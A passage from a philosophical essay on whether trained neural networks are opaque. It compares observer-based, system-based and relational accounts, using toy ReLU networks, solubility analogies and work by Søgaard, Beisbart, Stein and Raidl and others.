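where μ is the input at which the probability is one half, and s sets how gradually it rises. If x is hours of study, μ is 10 and s is 2, a student who studies for 10 hours has a 50% chance of passing an exam, and one who studies for 14 hours has a chance of about 88%. A unit with the sigmoid function does essentially this calculation on a weighted sum of its inputs. Statisticians understand logistic regression. If we understand one unit, Guest and colleagues ask, "what is the difference when there are many hundreds or thousands?"

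One difference is in what the units can compute. Suppose we want a logistic regression to do the task of networks A and B, and count its answer as 1 whenever the probability is above one half. That happens exactly when the weighted sum w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is positive. The four cases then make these demands:

- (0, 0) should give 0, so b must not be positive.
- (1, 0) should give 1, so w1 + b must be positive.
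- (0, 1) should give 1, so w2 + b must be positive.
- (1, 1) should give 0, so w1 + w2 + b must not be positive.

Adding the second and third conditions shows that w1 + w2 + 2b is positive. Since b is zero or negative, subtracting b cannot make the sum smaller, so w1 + w2 + b is also positive, which contradicts the last condition. No single unit of this kind can compute the function, whatever its weights, but two ReLU units and an output can.

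The gap between neural networks and logistic regression widens as the networks get larger. Computer scientists have proved that networks can in principle carry out any procedure that a computer can, if they are large enough and run in a loop, as a chatbot does when it reads back its own output. Training may never find most of these procedures, and nobody knows how many it can find. But trained networks play chess at the level of strong human players, while a logistic regression cannot pick out the legal moves in a position.

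Guest and colleagues could object that this is a point about power, and that adding units introduces nothing mysterious. That is true, since A consists only of its units and their connections. But someone could know everything about A's second unit, which computes relu(x1 + x2 − 1), without knowing that its role is to cancel the first. It does this only because the output multiplies it by −2. Understanding A means understanding how its units work together, and this is most of the work of understanding a network with thousands of units.

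They also describe networks as "turbo-charged statistical models" that can provide only correlations. A and B already do more than that in the narrow sense of the word, because the correct output across the four test cases has no correlation with either input alone. For example, the output is 1 half the time whether x1 is 0 or 1. If "correlation" covers any pattern in the data, the description is hard to dispute but explains very little. Gyges accepts that a language model is a bundle of statistics about words but finds the phrase "just statistics" misleading, in the same way that knowing rivers are "just water" tells you almost nothing about any given river.

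### Is a network a kind of database?

Guest and colleagues concede that we do not understand the data that a model holds in compressed form. They compare networks to databases, using the example of a library that scans its documents so that people can search them by computer. The contents of the documents are interesting, but nobody would call the search software a mystery.

The comparison fits a network that memorises its examples. But people wrote the library's search software separately from the documents. In a trained network, the same weights both hold the information and determine how the network handles a new input, and nobody wrote the rule for using them. A database containing the four rows that A and B "store" perfectly would find no entry for (0.5, 0.5). A returns 1 for that input and B returns 0, a difference that cannot come from the data because both store the same rows.

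Compression requires a method. A chess network might reduce each position to a count of the pieces, with three points for a knight and five for a rook. This would save much space, and it would also determine how the network judges positions that nobody has played. The writer Ted Chiang, who compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web in 2023, noted that the best way to compress a million worked sums would probably be to derive the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator. There are 10^20 pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, too many for any network to memorise. So a network that reliably adds unfamiliar numbers must have some procedure for adding, and a person who says she does not understand "the data inside the model" has not yet found out what that procedure is.

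### Pendulums and gases

Guest and colleagues point out that every computational system behaves in ways we cannot predict or control. One of their examples is the double pendulum, a pendulum that hangs from the end of another. Physicists know its equations, but a tiny change in the starting position soon leads to a very different motion. It would be silly to conclude from this that physicists do not understand the pendulum.

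The pendulum comparison is a good reply to anyone who calls networks mysterious merely because they are surprising, but the researchers have nearly the opposite complaint. Although they can find a network's output for any input by running it, they lack a short account of how it works. People have a short account of how the pendulum moves, even though they cannot forecast where it will be in a minute.

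Critics prefer the example of a gas, which is roughly an enormous number of tiny billiard balls. Someone who understands how one ball bounces off another understands a game of pool well enough, but physicists who knew how single particles behave still had a lot to learn about large collections of them. They learned it by developing statistical mechanics, which explains properties such as pressure and temperature, and no physicist would say that it added nothing to their understanding.

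The analogy shows that we can understand the parts of a system and still have something important to discover about the whole. It gives less reason to expect a similar success with networks. Statistical mechanics can use averages because the molecules of a gas are much alike, but training gives each weight in a network its own value. Averaging over the weights of A would destroy the pattern that makes A work.

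### How much depends on the word "understand"

Much of the dispute is over a word. Both sides agree that people know the arithmetic, the training procedure and the objective. Gyges says we must know these, since somebody had to write them down, but that we do not know which statistics training has extracted or how they fit together. Guest and colleagues admit something similar about compressed data, though they call it ignorance of the data and Gyges calls it ignorance of the network. Guest and colleagues are right to resist the leap from "we do not know how it works" to "it may be conscious", which neither description supports.

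It remains a factual question whether large trained networks contain procedures that work beyond their training examples or little more than stored associations. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that a model may predict well because it has identified a real causal structure, captured a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or exploited an accident of its training data. Models of all three kinds can get the same test score and then perform differently on new cases, as A and B do. To find out which kind a particular network is, someone has to look inside it or test it on inputs chosen to tell the three apart, because knowing its purpose and parts is not enough.

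The already-understood view could turn out to be nearly right about some networks. Gyges suggests that a network with nothing wasted might have no explanation shorter than itself. An engineer with its weights would then already have the only complete account of it. She still could not hold that account in her head, and the reason would lie at least partly in the network.

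## The view that some of the opacity lies in the system

People who hold the system view can agree that ignorance is a state of the observer, but they claim that some of its causes lie in the network or its training. Many AI researchers assume something like this when they classify kinds of model as transparent or opaque.

### Trees, linear models and networks

In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" among researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops tools for making AI systems easier to understand. The view is that opacity is an intrinsic property of learned systems. On this view, deep networks are black boxes because they are complex and do not work with meaningful symbols, while linear models, decision trees and lists of rules are transparent in themselves. A person can supposedly work through a transparent model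 from beginning to end.

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A decision tree applies a series of tests. A tree for the staircase light would first test whether switch 1 is up. If it is, the light should be on only when switch 2 is down, and if it isn't, only when switch 2 is up. This tree is easier to follow than a list of nine weights.

But a tree can be too large for anyone to follow. For inputs between 0 and 1, network A is equivalent to a tree with a single question, whether x1 + x2 is greater than 1. If not, the output is x1 + x2, and if so, it is 2 − (x1 + x2). We could rewrite any network of relu units in this way, because each unit is either on or off for a given input, and once we know which units are on, only a weighted sum remains. With 300 units there are up to 2^300 combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10^90. Many of these combinations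 may never occur, but even a tiny fraction of them would make a tree that nobody could read. If trees were transparent in themselves, we could make every such network transparent by rewriting it.

Facchini and Termine object instead that the received view ignores what people want from a model. They write that researchers who study human vision regard deep networks as more transparent than systems of rules, because a network shows how something built roughly like a brain could perform the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree and a deep network equally opaque, since neither reveals the biological mechanism.

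These examples are weaker than the one about size. The biologist does not understand the disease, but she can still follow the questions in the tree. The vision researchers have found that networks are better at explaining brains, but this does not make the networks easier to explain. So the received view may be right that a small tree's mechanism is easier to understand than a deep network's, but it is wrong to attribute this to the kind of model.

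### Opacity that a better observer could not remove

Most accounts trace opacity to a limit of the agent, such as a lack of technical skill, a failure to follow good practice or, for Humphreys, the agent's nature. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity in computer simulations and machine learning is "agent-neutral", meaning it does not arise from such limits, and "agent-independent", meaning it does not respond to them, so they cannot explain it.

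The reasoning is sound but incomplete. If a driver cannot read a road sign, and neither glasses nor moving closer helps, the fault is probably in the sign. The claim still needs cases in which the ignorance would remain however much we improved the observer.

Alvarado's earlier article with the philosopher John Symons, *Can we trust Big Data* (Symons and Alvarado 2016), does not use these terms but offers some candidates. It traces the most important problems with large software systems to the software itself and "not mere contingent limitations on the part of agents". One of its examples is legacy code, which earlier engineers wrote, often in a language that is now out of favour. The code may work even though nobody who now uses it knows exactly how. Engineers often work around such code, and in a system they cannot switch off, like flight control, they have to patch it while it runs.

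Legacy code is a poor example of opacity that does not depend on the observer. A programmer who learned the old language might well work out what the code does, and its original author could perhaps explain it. Symons and Alvarado's example of patterns that appear only when a simulation runs has a similar weakness, because an observer with a faster computer can run the simulation and see them.

The best candidate for a source of opacity in the system itself is the number of paths through a program. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, argue that the number of conditional instructions ("if this, do that") in software sets it apart from older scientific methods. A program with n independent yes-or-no branches has 2^n possible paths. With 10 branches there are 1,024, which a computer can test almost instantly. With 50 there are about 10^15, and a computer testing a million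 paths a second would need roughly 36 years. With 100 it would need about 4 × 10^16 years. Testing a few million paths would leave nearly all of them untried, and Symons and Horner argue that this limits the standard techniques for finding and correcting errors.

Defenders of ordinary software reply that nobody has to test every path through a well-designed program. If its 50 branches fall into ten separate modules of five branches each, an engineer can test each module on its own, which takes 10 × 32 = 320 tests. This works only if the modules do not interfere with one another, which good programmers work to ensure. Nobody does the same for the parts of a trained network, so engineers cannot assume that those parts can be tested separately.

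This difference between systems is real and matters to anyone who has to check them, but it does not make the opacity independent of the observer in the way Alvarado wants. A faster observer could test more paths, and a cleverer one might find a way to divide up a program that was not designed in modules. Unless there are proofs that no observer could do this efficiently, improving the observer still reduces the opacity, though very slowly.

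### Which features make a network hard to understand?

The computer scientist and philosopher Anders Søgaard took a more practical approach, and Stein and Raidl (2026) compare his project with their own in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. He asked which features of deep networks are each sufficient to make a model opaque. An expert who inspects a model might be unable to say why it generally gives the outputs it does, or how its training data led to its weights, and Søgaard treated these as separate problems. A doctor could likewise justify a diagnosis by pointing to a patch on an X-ray that looks like a tumour, or by citing past patients with the same symptoms who turned out to have cancer.

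To test whether a feature makes networks opaque, Søgaard adds it to a small model that people already understand and asks whether they would still understand the result. He tests one feature at a time. Removing a feature from a network would be a bad test, because the network may be opaque for several reasons. Similarly, a book that is hard to read because of both its subject and its long sentences will still be hard with shorter sentences. His starting models include the small decision tree and the naive Bayes classifier, which might count how often each word appears in positive and negative film reviews, then treat the words of a new review as independent pieces of evidence. The table gives his answers.

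| Feature | Enough to hide why the model gives its outputs? | Enough to hide how training led to its weights? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size: the model has a very large number of weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity: its values can be any number, not just yes or no | No | No |
| Nonlinearity: it contains functions that bend, such as relu | No | No |
| Instrumentality: nobody has given its inner parts a meaning | No | No |
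| Incrementality: it learns from small batches of data in a certain order | No | Yes |

Continuity and nonlinearity fail the test because small models that people understand already have them. Naive Bayes works with probabilities, which are continuous, and decision trees are nonlinear. Søgaard also compares ReLU to a simple tax system in which a rate applies only above a threshold. Instrumentality fails too, because people regularly combine several quantities into one and still understand the result. Momentum, for example, is mass times velocity, and mass is itself volume times density.

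Size is a different source of opacity. If a short review has four positive words and two negative ones, we can say that the four outweighed the two. As the review gets longer, there are soon too many relevant words to keep in mind, even though naive Bayes treats each one separately. But it is still easy to say how training set any number in the model, because each comes from a simple count.

The opposite is true of incrementality. Even in a network with only two weights, training on thousands of examples might have adjusted each weight many times, and the result could depend on the order of the examples. (A few algorithms guarantee the same model whatever the order.) But this history doesn't affect how hard the finished model is to understand. A random draw of starting weights could in principle produce exactly the weights that another network reached through training, and the two networks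 would be equally hard to understand.

One worry is that features which don't make a model opaque separately may do so together. Søgaard replies that other kinds of model are also large, built from parts without a given meaning, and trained in increments, and that experts often regard them as transparent. He knows of no small model whose outputs are opaque, and offers the bold hypothesis that none exists. This is reasonable evidence that the features other than size don't make small models opaque, but it leaves open whether they make large models harder to understand. A million relu units whose effects depend on one another may be much harder to understand than a million word counts that we add up.

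Size alone is not quite enough either. Suppose we add a million units to network B and give each an output weight of zero. B now has millions more weights, but it still computes the distance between its inputs, and anyone who spots the zeros can ignore the new units. A large model is hard to understand when its details do not follow a pattern that the observer can find. Søgaard's argument works for long reviews because so many of the words matter.

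### Why training is hard to follow

Stein and Raidl focus on training, which they think is opaque even to people with full access to it. One phenomenon they have in mind is that networks can fit noisy data perfectly and still do well on new examples, which surprised researchers. To explain the opacity, Stein and Raidl draw on the study of complex systems such as weather and animal populations. A network's weights at any moment are like the state of such a system, the training algorithm is like the law by which it changes, and the training data are like its environment. They argue that training shares three properties with these systems, each of which limits what researchers can understand.

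The first is sensitivity to the starting point. Stein and Raidl illustrate it with a formula that biologists use for the size of a population in successive generations:

x_next = r · x · (1 − x)

With r = 4, a starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.530 in the tenth generation, while a starting value of 0.52 gives about 0.996.

The recipe for drawing a neural network's random starting weights matters more than their exact values. Glorot and Bengio, whose experiments Stein and Raidl discuss, compared two recipes that differed only in how widely they spread the weights, and found differences in test error of up to 12% for networks with tanh units. He and colleagues found that a network trained successfully with one recipe and did not train at all with another. Part of the reason is that tanh is nearly flat for large inputs. Training changes a weight in proportion to the slope of the function,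 so a weight that feeds a unit on the flat part barely changes.

This sensitivity is milder than the population formula's, because changing the recipe alters every starting weight at once. The ignorance was also not permanent, since the researchers who described these failures worked out why they happened and proposed better recipes. Stein and Raidl are still right that practitioners often have to guess, because it is hard to predict what a recipe will do before training starts.

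Training also involves feedback between weights. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight w and then by a weight v, and should output 1 when the input is 1. If the loss is the squared error, its slope with respect to w is 2v(vw − 1). When w and v are both 0.1, the slope is about −0.2. When w is 0.1 and v is 2, it is −3.2, so the next step moves w about 16 times as far. The change in w alters the slope for v, and the resulting change in v alters the next step for w. In a large network, every weight can affect the steps of the others.

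As a result, researchers struggle to find a usable formula for how the weights of a realistic network develop. Instead, they run experiments and generalise from them, which carries the usual risks of statistical inference. Stein and Raidl cite a review by Herrmann and colleagues, who found that machine learning experiments are often biased towards the result the researchers hope for, and that some findings do not replicate.

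Training depends on the data in ways that are hard to predict. Bengio and colleagues taught a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles and then switching to more varied shapes. How well it did on new shapes depended on when they switched. Koh and Liang altered a single training image too slightly for people to notice, and the newly trained network reversed its answers on 16 of 30 test images.

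Stein and Raidl conclude that opacity of this kind "is not a matter of lack of access or cognitive limitation". They add that some of it may be irreducible, because removing the properties that cause it would fundamentally change how networks learn. For example, a network that did not respond to its training data would not learn.

Their case about access is good, since the researchers in their examples could inspect everything, but their case about cognitive limitation is much weaker. By understanding training, they mostly mean foreseeing roughly how it will go without doing the exact calculations, which is a standard for people who cannot do the calculations quickly. Koh and Liang's altered image surprises someone who looks at it, but a computer comparing the original and altered files would find the difference immediately, even if working out its effect would take longer.

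The argument for irreducibility also has a gap, because a property may be essential to a process without making the process impossible to understand. Feedback between foxes and rabbits is essential to how their numbers change, and nobody can predict each hunt. But Stein and Raidl themselves note that researchers can describe the rise and fall of the two populations mathematically. They suggest looking for a similarly coarse description of training. If one exists, some of the opacity is reducible.

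Not knowing the order in which a network saw its training examples comes closer to what Alvarado describes. Engineers often keep no record of this order, and because more than one training history can end in the same weights, even an observer of unlimited intelligence could not be sure of the history from the weights alone. But a colleague who had kept a record would know the history, and neither of them would need it to work out what the finished network does. Nobody trained networks A and B, for example, and we understand them perfectly well.

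### Is opacity a structural feature?

Herrera, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *From Apophatic Interpretability to Accountable Explainability*, extend the claim from training to complex models in general. They call opacity "a structural feature of complex models", not a failure of disclosure. They write that it can prevent stable human understanding even when a system is deterministic and fully specified. In theology, "apophatic" describes the practice of saying only what God is not. Herrera and colleagues use the term for an approach to interpretability that is disciplined about the limits of what anyone can claim to know about a model. They want institutions to govern opacity through monitoring, audits and rules about when to refuse to rely on a system, rather than treat it as a gap that more transparency will close.

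They are right that disclosure is not enough, as network A's nine weights show. But a little algebra made those weights intelligible, so people may eventually understand a complete specification that they do not understand now. And because these models are hard for *humans* to understand, calling their opacity structural still involves a reference to the observer.

### The same observers with different systems

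The best argument for the system view compares two networks and needs no theory of complexity. Suppose a group of engineers spends a week with network A and another week with a large language model, using the same tools. They will understand A within minutes but will not understand the language model by the end of the second week. Since the engineers are the same, the difference must lie in the systems. This reverses the argument from unchanged weights, which kept the network the same and changed what people knew.

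A defender of the observer view can reply that each of these features causes difficulty only for observers with limited memory and time. Laplace's demon could keep a billion numbers in mind and calculate every step at once, so neither size nor feedback would be an obstacle to it. Søgaard's own argument about size depends on the limits of short-term memory, and he accepts that every calculation in a network is explicit and that people could in theory print it out. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, reads even Humphreys's essential opacity as a condition of agents with bounded abilities in real situations, rather than of the process alone. Schliesser leaves open whether such opacity comes from physical reality or merely from a judgement about costs and benefits. If it comes from such a judgement, an observer with more resources or patience could remove it.

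The reply is that every real observer is limited. A team of engineers with a data centre has far more memory than one person with a pencil, but still a finite amount. More importantly, limits that were the same in both weeks cannot explain why the engineers succeeded in one and failed in the other. If a bridge holds under a car and collapses under a lorry, its limited strength does not explain the difference, because its strength was the same both times.

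This rejoinder successfully defends the modest version of the system view, that a network's size and the way its many parts depend on one another help to explain why people do not understand it. Søgaard's finding about size still holds as a claim about observers with something like human memory, provided that the details do not follow a pattern they can find. Stein and Raidl's three properties are still reasons why training is hard to foresee. The rejoinder does not give the same support to Alvarado's stronger claim, that some of this opacity would remain however much the observer improved, because the comparison of the two weeks does not show what better engineers would have understood.

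Even the modest version needs some care, because one observer can find one system harder to understand than another without it being more opaque in itself. A Finn who reads a Finnish newspaper easily may be lost in a Hungarian one, but we should not conclude that Hungarian is more obscure, because a Hungarian reader would have the opposite experience. There is little risk of this mistake when comparing network A with a language model, since it is hard to imagine anyone who could work out the language model but not A. The risk is greater with two networks of similar size if the units of one respond to things that people have words for and the units of the other do not. An observer with different concepts might find the second network easier.

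## The view that opacity is a relation between system, observer and question

On the relational view, it makes little sense to ask how hard a neural network is to understand without saying who is trying to understand it and what they want to find out, just as it makes little sense to ask how hard a Hungarian newspaper is to read without saying who is reading it. People who hold this view can still agree that a network's structure makes it hard to understand.

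### Opacity as a disposition

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, starts from the dictionary definition of "opaque" as hard to see through or hard to understand. He proposes that opacity is a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. A disposition is a tendency that a thing has even when nothing brings it out. For example, a glass is fragile even if nobody has dropped it. Beisbart was writing about computer simulations, but he meant the account to cover other scientific methods, including machine learning.

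Beisbart's proposal separates opacity from ignorance. Suppose the nine weights of network A are lying in a drawer and nobody has looked at them. Nobody knows how A works, but A is not opaque in Beisbart's sense, because anyone who opened the drawer and knew some algebra could soon find out. Humphreys's weaker definition requires only that somebody does not know all the relevant elements, so it would make A opaque to everyone. Beisbart objects that a lack of knowledge is not opacity unless something makes the knowledge hard to get. He also rejects defining opacity as the impossibility of knowledge, because then nobody could ever overcome it.

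Difficulty comes in degrees, so opacity does too. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, points out that a process can be more opaque to one person than to another, or more opaque to someone today than after a month of study. He adds that some opacity may remain however much an agent learns, because of the agent's nature. Beisbart suggests that when we call something simply "opaque", we mean that it is more opaque than a standard set by the context. "Tall" works the same way, since someone who is tall for a jockey may be short for a basketball player.

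### Why knowing every step is not enough

Beisbart's main criticism of Humphreys concerns the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". His example is the British climate model HadCM3, which predicted that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. We could divide this calculation into a few large steps, each of which gives the state of the model's climate at a certain time. These steps are clearly relevant, but a scientist can look up the result of each one, so the simulation does not count as opaque. We could also divide the calculation into single additions and multiplications. Nobody could know all of those, but it is doubtful that each is relevant, and if they are not, the simulation still does not count as opaque.

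The dilemma is slightly too simple, because some steps of intermediate size may be both relevant and too numerous to know. But it describes the position of someone with a language model quite well. The large steps are a few dozen layers, which the engineers chose. The small ones are billions of multiplications, hardly any of which matters alone. People want to understand something between these two levels, and they can't list the relevant elements in advance because identifying them is most of the work.

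Even complete knowledge of the steps might not be enough to understand the outcome. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every calculation in a simulation and has checked them all. She knows that a certain variable rose above 1 at one step, and that at the step before, it was above 0.8 and two other variables were above 0.1. She may still not see that the earlier values are the reason for the later one, or be able to tell what would have happened if one of the calculations had gone differently. Beisbart, like many philosophers who write about understanding, thinks that someone who understands an outcome can work out how it would have changed under slightly different conditions. For the sea-level prediction, that might mean saying what the model would have predicted if its programmers had represented clouds in another way.

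Scientists could change the clouds and run the model again, but Beisbart answers that this takes too much computing. According to one study he cites, a low-resolution version of HadCM3 needed about four hours of processor time on a certain chip for each simulated month. At that rate, simulating the 110 years from 1990 to 2100 would take about 220 days. This answer works less well for neural networks, since a chatbot responds to a changed question in seconds. Beisbart also answers that scientists who experiment with a simulation may learn that more of one thing leads to more of another, but often cannot make the precise predictions they need. This applies better to neural networks, since users of a chatbot similarly get a feel for what it will do without knowing when that feel will be wrong.

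### What solubility shows

Solubility is also a disposition, and it behaves much as the relational view says opacity does. At room temperature, a litre of water dissolves about 360 grams of table salt but less than half a gram of iodine. In hexane, a liquid made from petroleum, iodine dissolves fairly well and salt hardly at all. Which solid is more soluble therefore depends on the liquid. Salt dissolves in water because it consists of charged particles, and water molecules, which have a positive and a negative end, can pull those particles apart. This explanation depends on the structure of both substances, so solubility is neither subjective nor a fact about the liquid alone.

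What we mention in an explanation also depends on what we are comparing. If someone asks why salt dissolves in water but not in hexane, we have to mention a difference between the liquids, because the salt is the same. If they ask why water dissolves more salt than it does iodine, we have to mention a difference between the solids.

Similarly, the argument from unchanged weights can reveal only differences between people, and the comparison of the engineers' two weeks can reveal only differences between networks. Both arguments are sound, but neither shows that opacity is entirely a fact about the observer or entirely a fact about the network.

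Greif notes that writers on AI use "opacity" sometimes for a property of AI systems and sometimes for the situation of people facing them, often without saying which they mean. He finds that opacity depends on these people in two ways. Individuals differ in what they know and what they want to find out, and whole populations share limits on how much and what kind of information they can take in. These shared limits may explain why opacity easily looks like a property of the network alone. If a language model is opaque to every human being, people have little reason to add "to human beings", just as cooks call sugar soluble without adding "in water".

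### One system, many questions

So far the relation has two parties, a system and an observer. Zednik adds the question, using the example of a bank whose learned system estimates how risky a loan would be. He borrows from Tomsett and colleagues a list of six roles that people can have around such a system:

- An operator, such as a bank teller, has to know that a date of birth goes in with the year first.
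- An executor, who decides on the loan, has to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk.
- A decision-subject, the applicant, may want to know which factors led to a refusal.
- A data-subject, whose earlier loan was part of the training data, may want to know what personal information the system holds.
- An examiner, such as a regulator, has to find out whether the system treats a foreign place of birth as a sign of risk.
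- A creator, such as a software engineer, has to know which internal variables lead from the inputs to the output in order to change what the system does.

The system could be transparent to the teller and opaque to the engineer at the same time. The engineer may also be the only one of the six who needs to look inside it. Zednik remarks that several of the others learn more by "looking out" at the features of the world that the system's inputs and outputs represent.

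Even people who look inside a system may want to know different things. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes knowing which algorithm a program carries out, knowing how its code carries out that algorithm, and knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. She argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data. Someone who fully understands both the algorithm and the code would not find this fault in either.

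Creel thinks the missing knowledge about a trained network is knowledge of the algorithm it has learned, even when the network is small enough for engineers to trace how every unit responds to an image.

Facchini and Termine instead distinguish three kinds of opacity. Access opacity occurs when people have trouble finding out how a system is built and how it works. It can affect the training data and the training procedure as well as the finished model. For instance, it is practically impossible to work out which data shaped a system that learned from the open web. Semantic opacity occurs when people cannot give a usable meaning to the information in a system or to the steps that process it. They can usually give such a meaning to a rule written in symbols, but not to a weight of 0.37. Link opacity occurs when scientists use a system to study something else, such as a disease, and learn too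 little from it about the causes, mechanisms or laws involved.

These distinctions better explain why some vision scientists regard deep networks as more transparent than rule-based models. For them, a rule-based model has less access opacity than a deep network but more link opacity, because it gives no indication of how brain cells could follow the rules. Computer scientists who call the rule-based model more transparent are answering a different question, so both groups can be right.

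### How a model works and what it has found

Greif describes a related distinction, which he takes from Boge. An observer may lack insight into how a model operates or into what in the world it represents. Chang and colleagues, the physicists who removed information from simulated particle collisions, gained some insight of the second kind only. They learned that the network had been relying on the particles' mass, but not how it calculated anything.

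Conversely, someone who knows exactly how each basic operation of a computer model works may still not know what the model represents. Greif compares these operations to the letters of an alphabet, which carry no meaning individually, so that learning the Hungarian alphabet isn't enough to read a Hungarian newspaper.

Scientists who know how a model works and what it represents may still not know whether the world works the same way. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, illustrates this with the economist Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregated neighbourhoods. Two kinds of coin on a checkerboard stand for two groups of people. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves, the board becomes segregated, even though a coin stays where it is when only 30% of its neighbours are of its own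 kind.

Anyone can understand Schelling's model of segregation in a few minutes, but it shows only how segregation could arise. To learn why real cities are segregated, we need evidence about why real people move, and many years passed before anyone tested Schelling's idea against such evidence. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it models "link uncertainty".

Network B illustrates the same point. Suppose a heating engineer feeds it temperature readings from the two ends of a pipe, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and notices that high outputs coincide with leaks. She knows how B works and that it is measuring a difference in temperature, but she cannot tell whether uneven heat cracks the pipe or leaking water cools one end. She could not find out by studying B's weights further, so she needs to investigate the pipe.

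Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty is the main thing preventing scientists from using a model to understand the world, not the model's complexity or opacity. This is convincing for Schelling's model, where it makes no difference whether somebody runs the rule on a computer or with coins. It is less convincing for a network whose workings are a complete mystery. The heating engineer knew what to investigate because she knew that B measured a difference. Scientists who have no idea what a network has picked up do not know which link they need evidence for.

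### The relation written out

The relation therefore needs places for a system, an observer and a question. It also needs one for resources, since opacity as Zednik reads it depends on them too. Written out in full, it says:

A system S is opaque to an observer X, for a question Q, to the degree that X would find it hard to answer Q about S using resources R.

The table fills in the places for network A and for a language model with eight billion weights, the same size as the one Transluce studied.

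| System S | Observer X | Question Q | Resources R | How difficult? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | Someone who knows school algebra | How does the output depend on the inputs? | The nine weights and a pencil | A few minutes' work |
| Network A | The same person | The same question | Only the results of the four tests | Impossible, since B gives the same results |
| Language model | An engineer | Which token does it rate as most likely after a given word? | The weights and a suitable computer | Seconds |
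| Language model | The same engineer | The same question | The weights and a pencil | More than 250 years |
| Language model | A team of researchers | Why did it say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9? | The weights, statistics on its activity and a second AI | Hard, but they found part of the answer |
| Language model | The same team | What is its whole mechanism? | The same resources | Nobody has done it |

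(The figure of 250 years assumes roughly one multiplication per weight, at one multiplication per second.)

Neither network has a single degree of opacity. The language model is transparent in one row and opaque in the next, although the same engineer is asking the same question with different equipment. Network A is opaque to anyone who has only the test results.

Many apparent contradictions between the other views disappear once we specify the observer and the question. The observer view requires only that a network is opaque to one observer, while another observer, or the same one with better resources, could understand it. The modest system view makes a claim about every observer in a certain class, for example that every human engineer with today's tools will find the language model harder to understand than network A. Both claims can be true, just as iodine can hardly dissolve in water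 and still dissolve in hexane.

Those who say language models are already understood and those who say they are not are mostly asking different questions. Guest and colleagues are right that a language model is not opaque to experts who ask what its parts are and what it is for. The researchers who say they do not understand such models are asking what procedure the weights carry out.

Alvarado's stronger claim, that some opacity persists however much the agent improves, is harder to reconcile with the observer view. If it means that the opacity would remain for every possible X with any R, it contradicts the claim that somebody could learn the mechanism while the weights stayed the same.

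When the relation is written out in full, it can be natural to call opacity a property of the network. "Opaque to every human engineer with today's tools" is true or false of a network, just as "poisonous to dogs" is true of chocolate. But the property is not intrinsic. If dogs evolved a better way to digest chocolate, it would stop being poisonous to them even though the chocolate hadn't changed. Likewise, a network could stop being opaque to engineers because someone invented a better tool.

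### Does opacity depend on arbitrary interests?

Beisbart raises a difficulty for the view that opacity depends on what people want to know. If an element is relevant only when the agent cares about it, nothing would be opaque to a person with no curiosity. A language model would become transparent to an engineer who lost interest in it, which is absurd.

The four-place relation avoids this result because Q need not be a question that X cares about. The relation depends on how difficult X would find Q if X tried to answer it. Although we choose Q, we do not choose how difficult it is for X, and a bored engineer would find it as difficult as an eager one with the same abilities.

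People can still pick a question to get the verdict they want. A company could call its model transparent because anyone can find out how many layers it has. It could also pick an observer who already knows the answer to the question.

Beisbart rules out both moves by fixing the question and the observer in advance. He asks why the outcome arose, and his observers are average scientists who know the model and how they programmed it, and who have just run it for the first time. He excludes scientists who have gained more insight by running it repeatedly. For a neural network, the corresponding observer might be a competent engineer on the day training ends, who has the weights and the data but has not yet had time to study them.

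This choice is a convention, like taking "soluble" to mean "soluble in water". It leaves some vagueness about who counts as average, but Beisbart thinks this does not matter in practice, because simulations are opaque however we settle it. The same seems true of large language models. In closer cases, such as a network with a hundred units, the verdict could depend on whether the average engineer has ever analyzed one.

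Greif observes that in many cases there is no universal standard for what counts as relevant. But this does not make people's questions arbitrary. In Zednik's bank example, the regulator's job requires asking about discrimination.

Scientific fields supply their own standards. Ratti (2026) illustrates this with psychiatry in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. Psychiatrists who study brain scans may pick out features their field considers important, such as the thickness of the cortex. When a network constructs its own features from the scans, it is hard to tell whether they reflect anything psychiatrists would consider relevant. A computer scientist could be satisfied with a mathematical description of the features, but psychiatrists would have good reason to want more.

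The observer is harder to identify when people use other machines to help them. Beisbart leaves open whether a person and a computer together could count as one observer. Suppose that an AI worked out the mechanism of a language model but could not explain it to anyone. The model would then be transparent to the AI but opaque to the engineers who ran it. Saying that the team of engineers and AI understood the model would be misleading, since the engineers would know only that the AI did.

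### Does the relation settle anything?

A critic could say that the four-place form only restates the dispute more neatly. Everybody already knew that some people understand more than others, and adding enough qualifications can turn almost any disagreement into agreement.

Treating opacity as a relation shows that Yudkowsky can be right that ignorance is a state of the observer while Søgaard is right that size makes networks harder to understand. It also shows that calling a network transparent or opaque, without saying to whom and for what question, is not yet a claim that evidence could decide. But the critic is right that this doesn't answer the questions that remain once the observer and the question are specified. Similarly, chemists who had noticed that solubility depends on the liquid still had to measure it and find out why some substances dissolve and others do not.

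People still disagree about whether some question about a network would be too difficult for every observer, whatever their resources. The relational view allows for this possibility but gives no reason to believe or deny it. It also assumes that Q has an answer. If someone asks for the single procedure by which a language model writes poems, and no such procedure exists, then even a perfect observer would fail to find it, but not out of ignorance, because there would be nothing to know.

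Another open question is how much of the difficulty in the table's last row comes from the resources available so far. To find out, researchers have to improve the tools while keeping the network and the question the same, and see whether they learn more.

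## What better tools have revealed in unchanged networks

Interpretability researchers routinely use better tools to study networks that have not changed. So far they have explained a few small networks almost completely and parts of some large ones.

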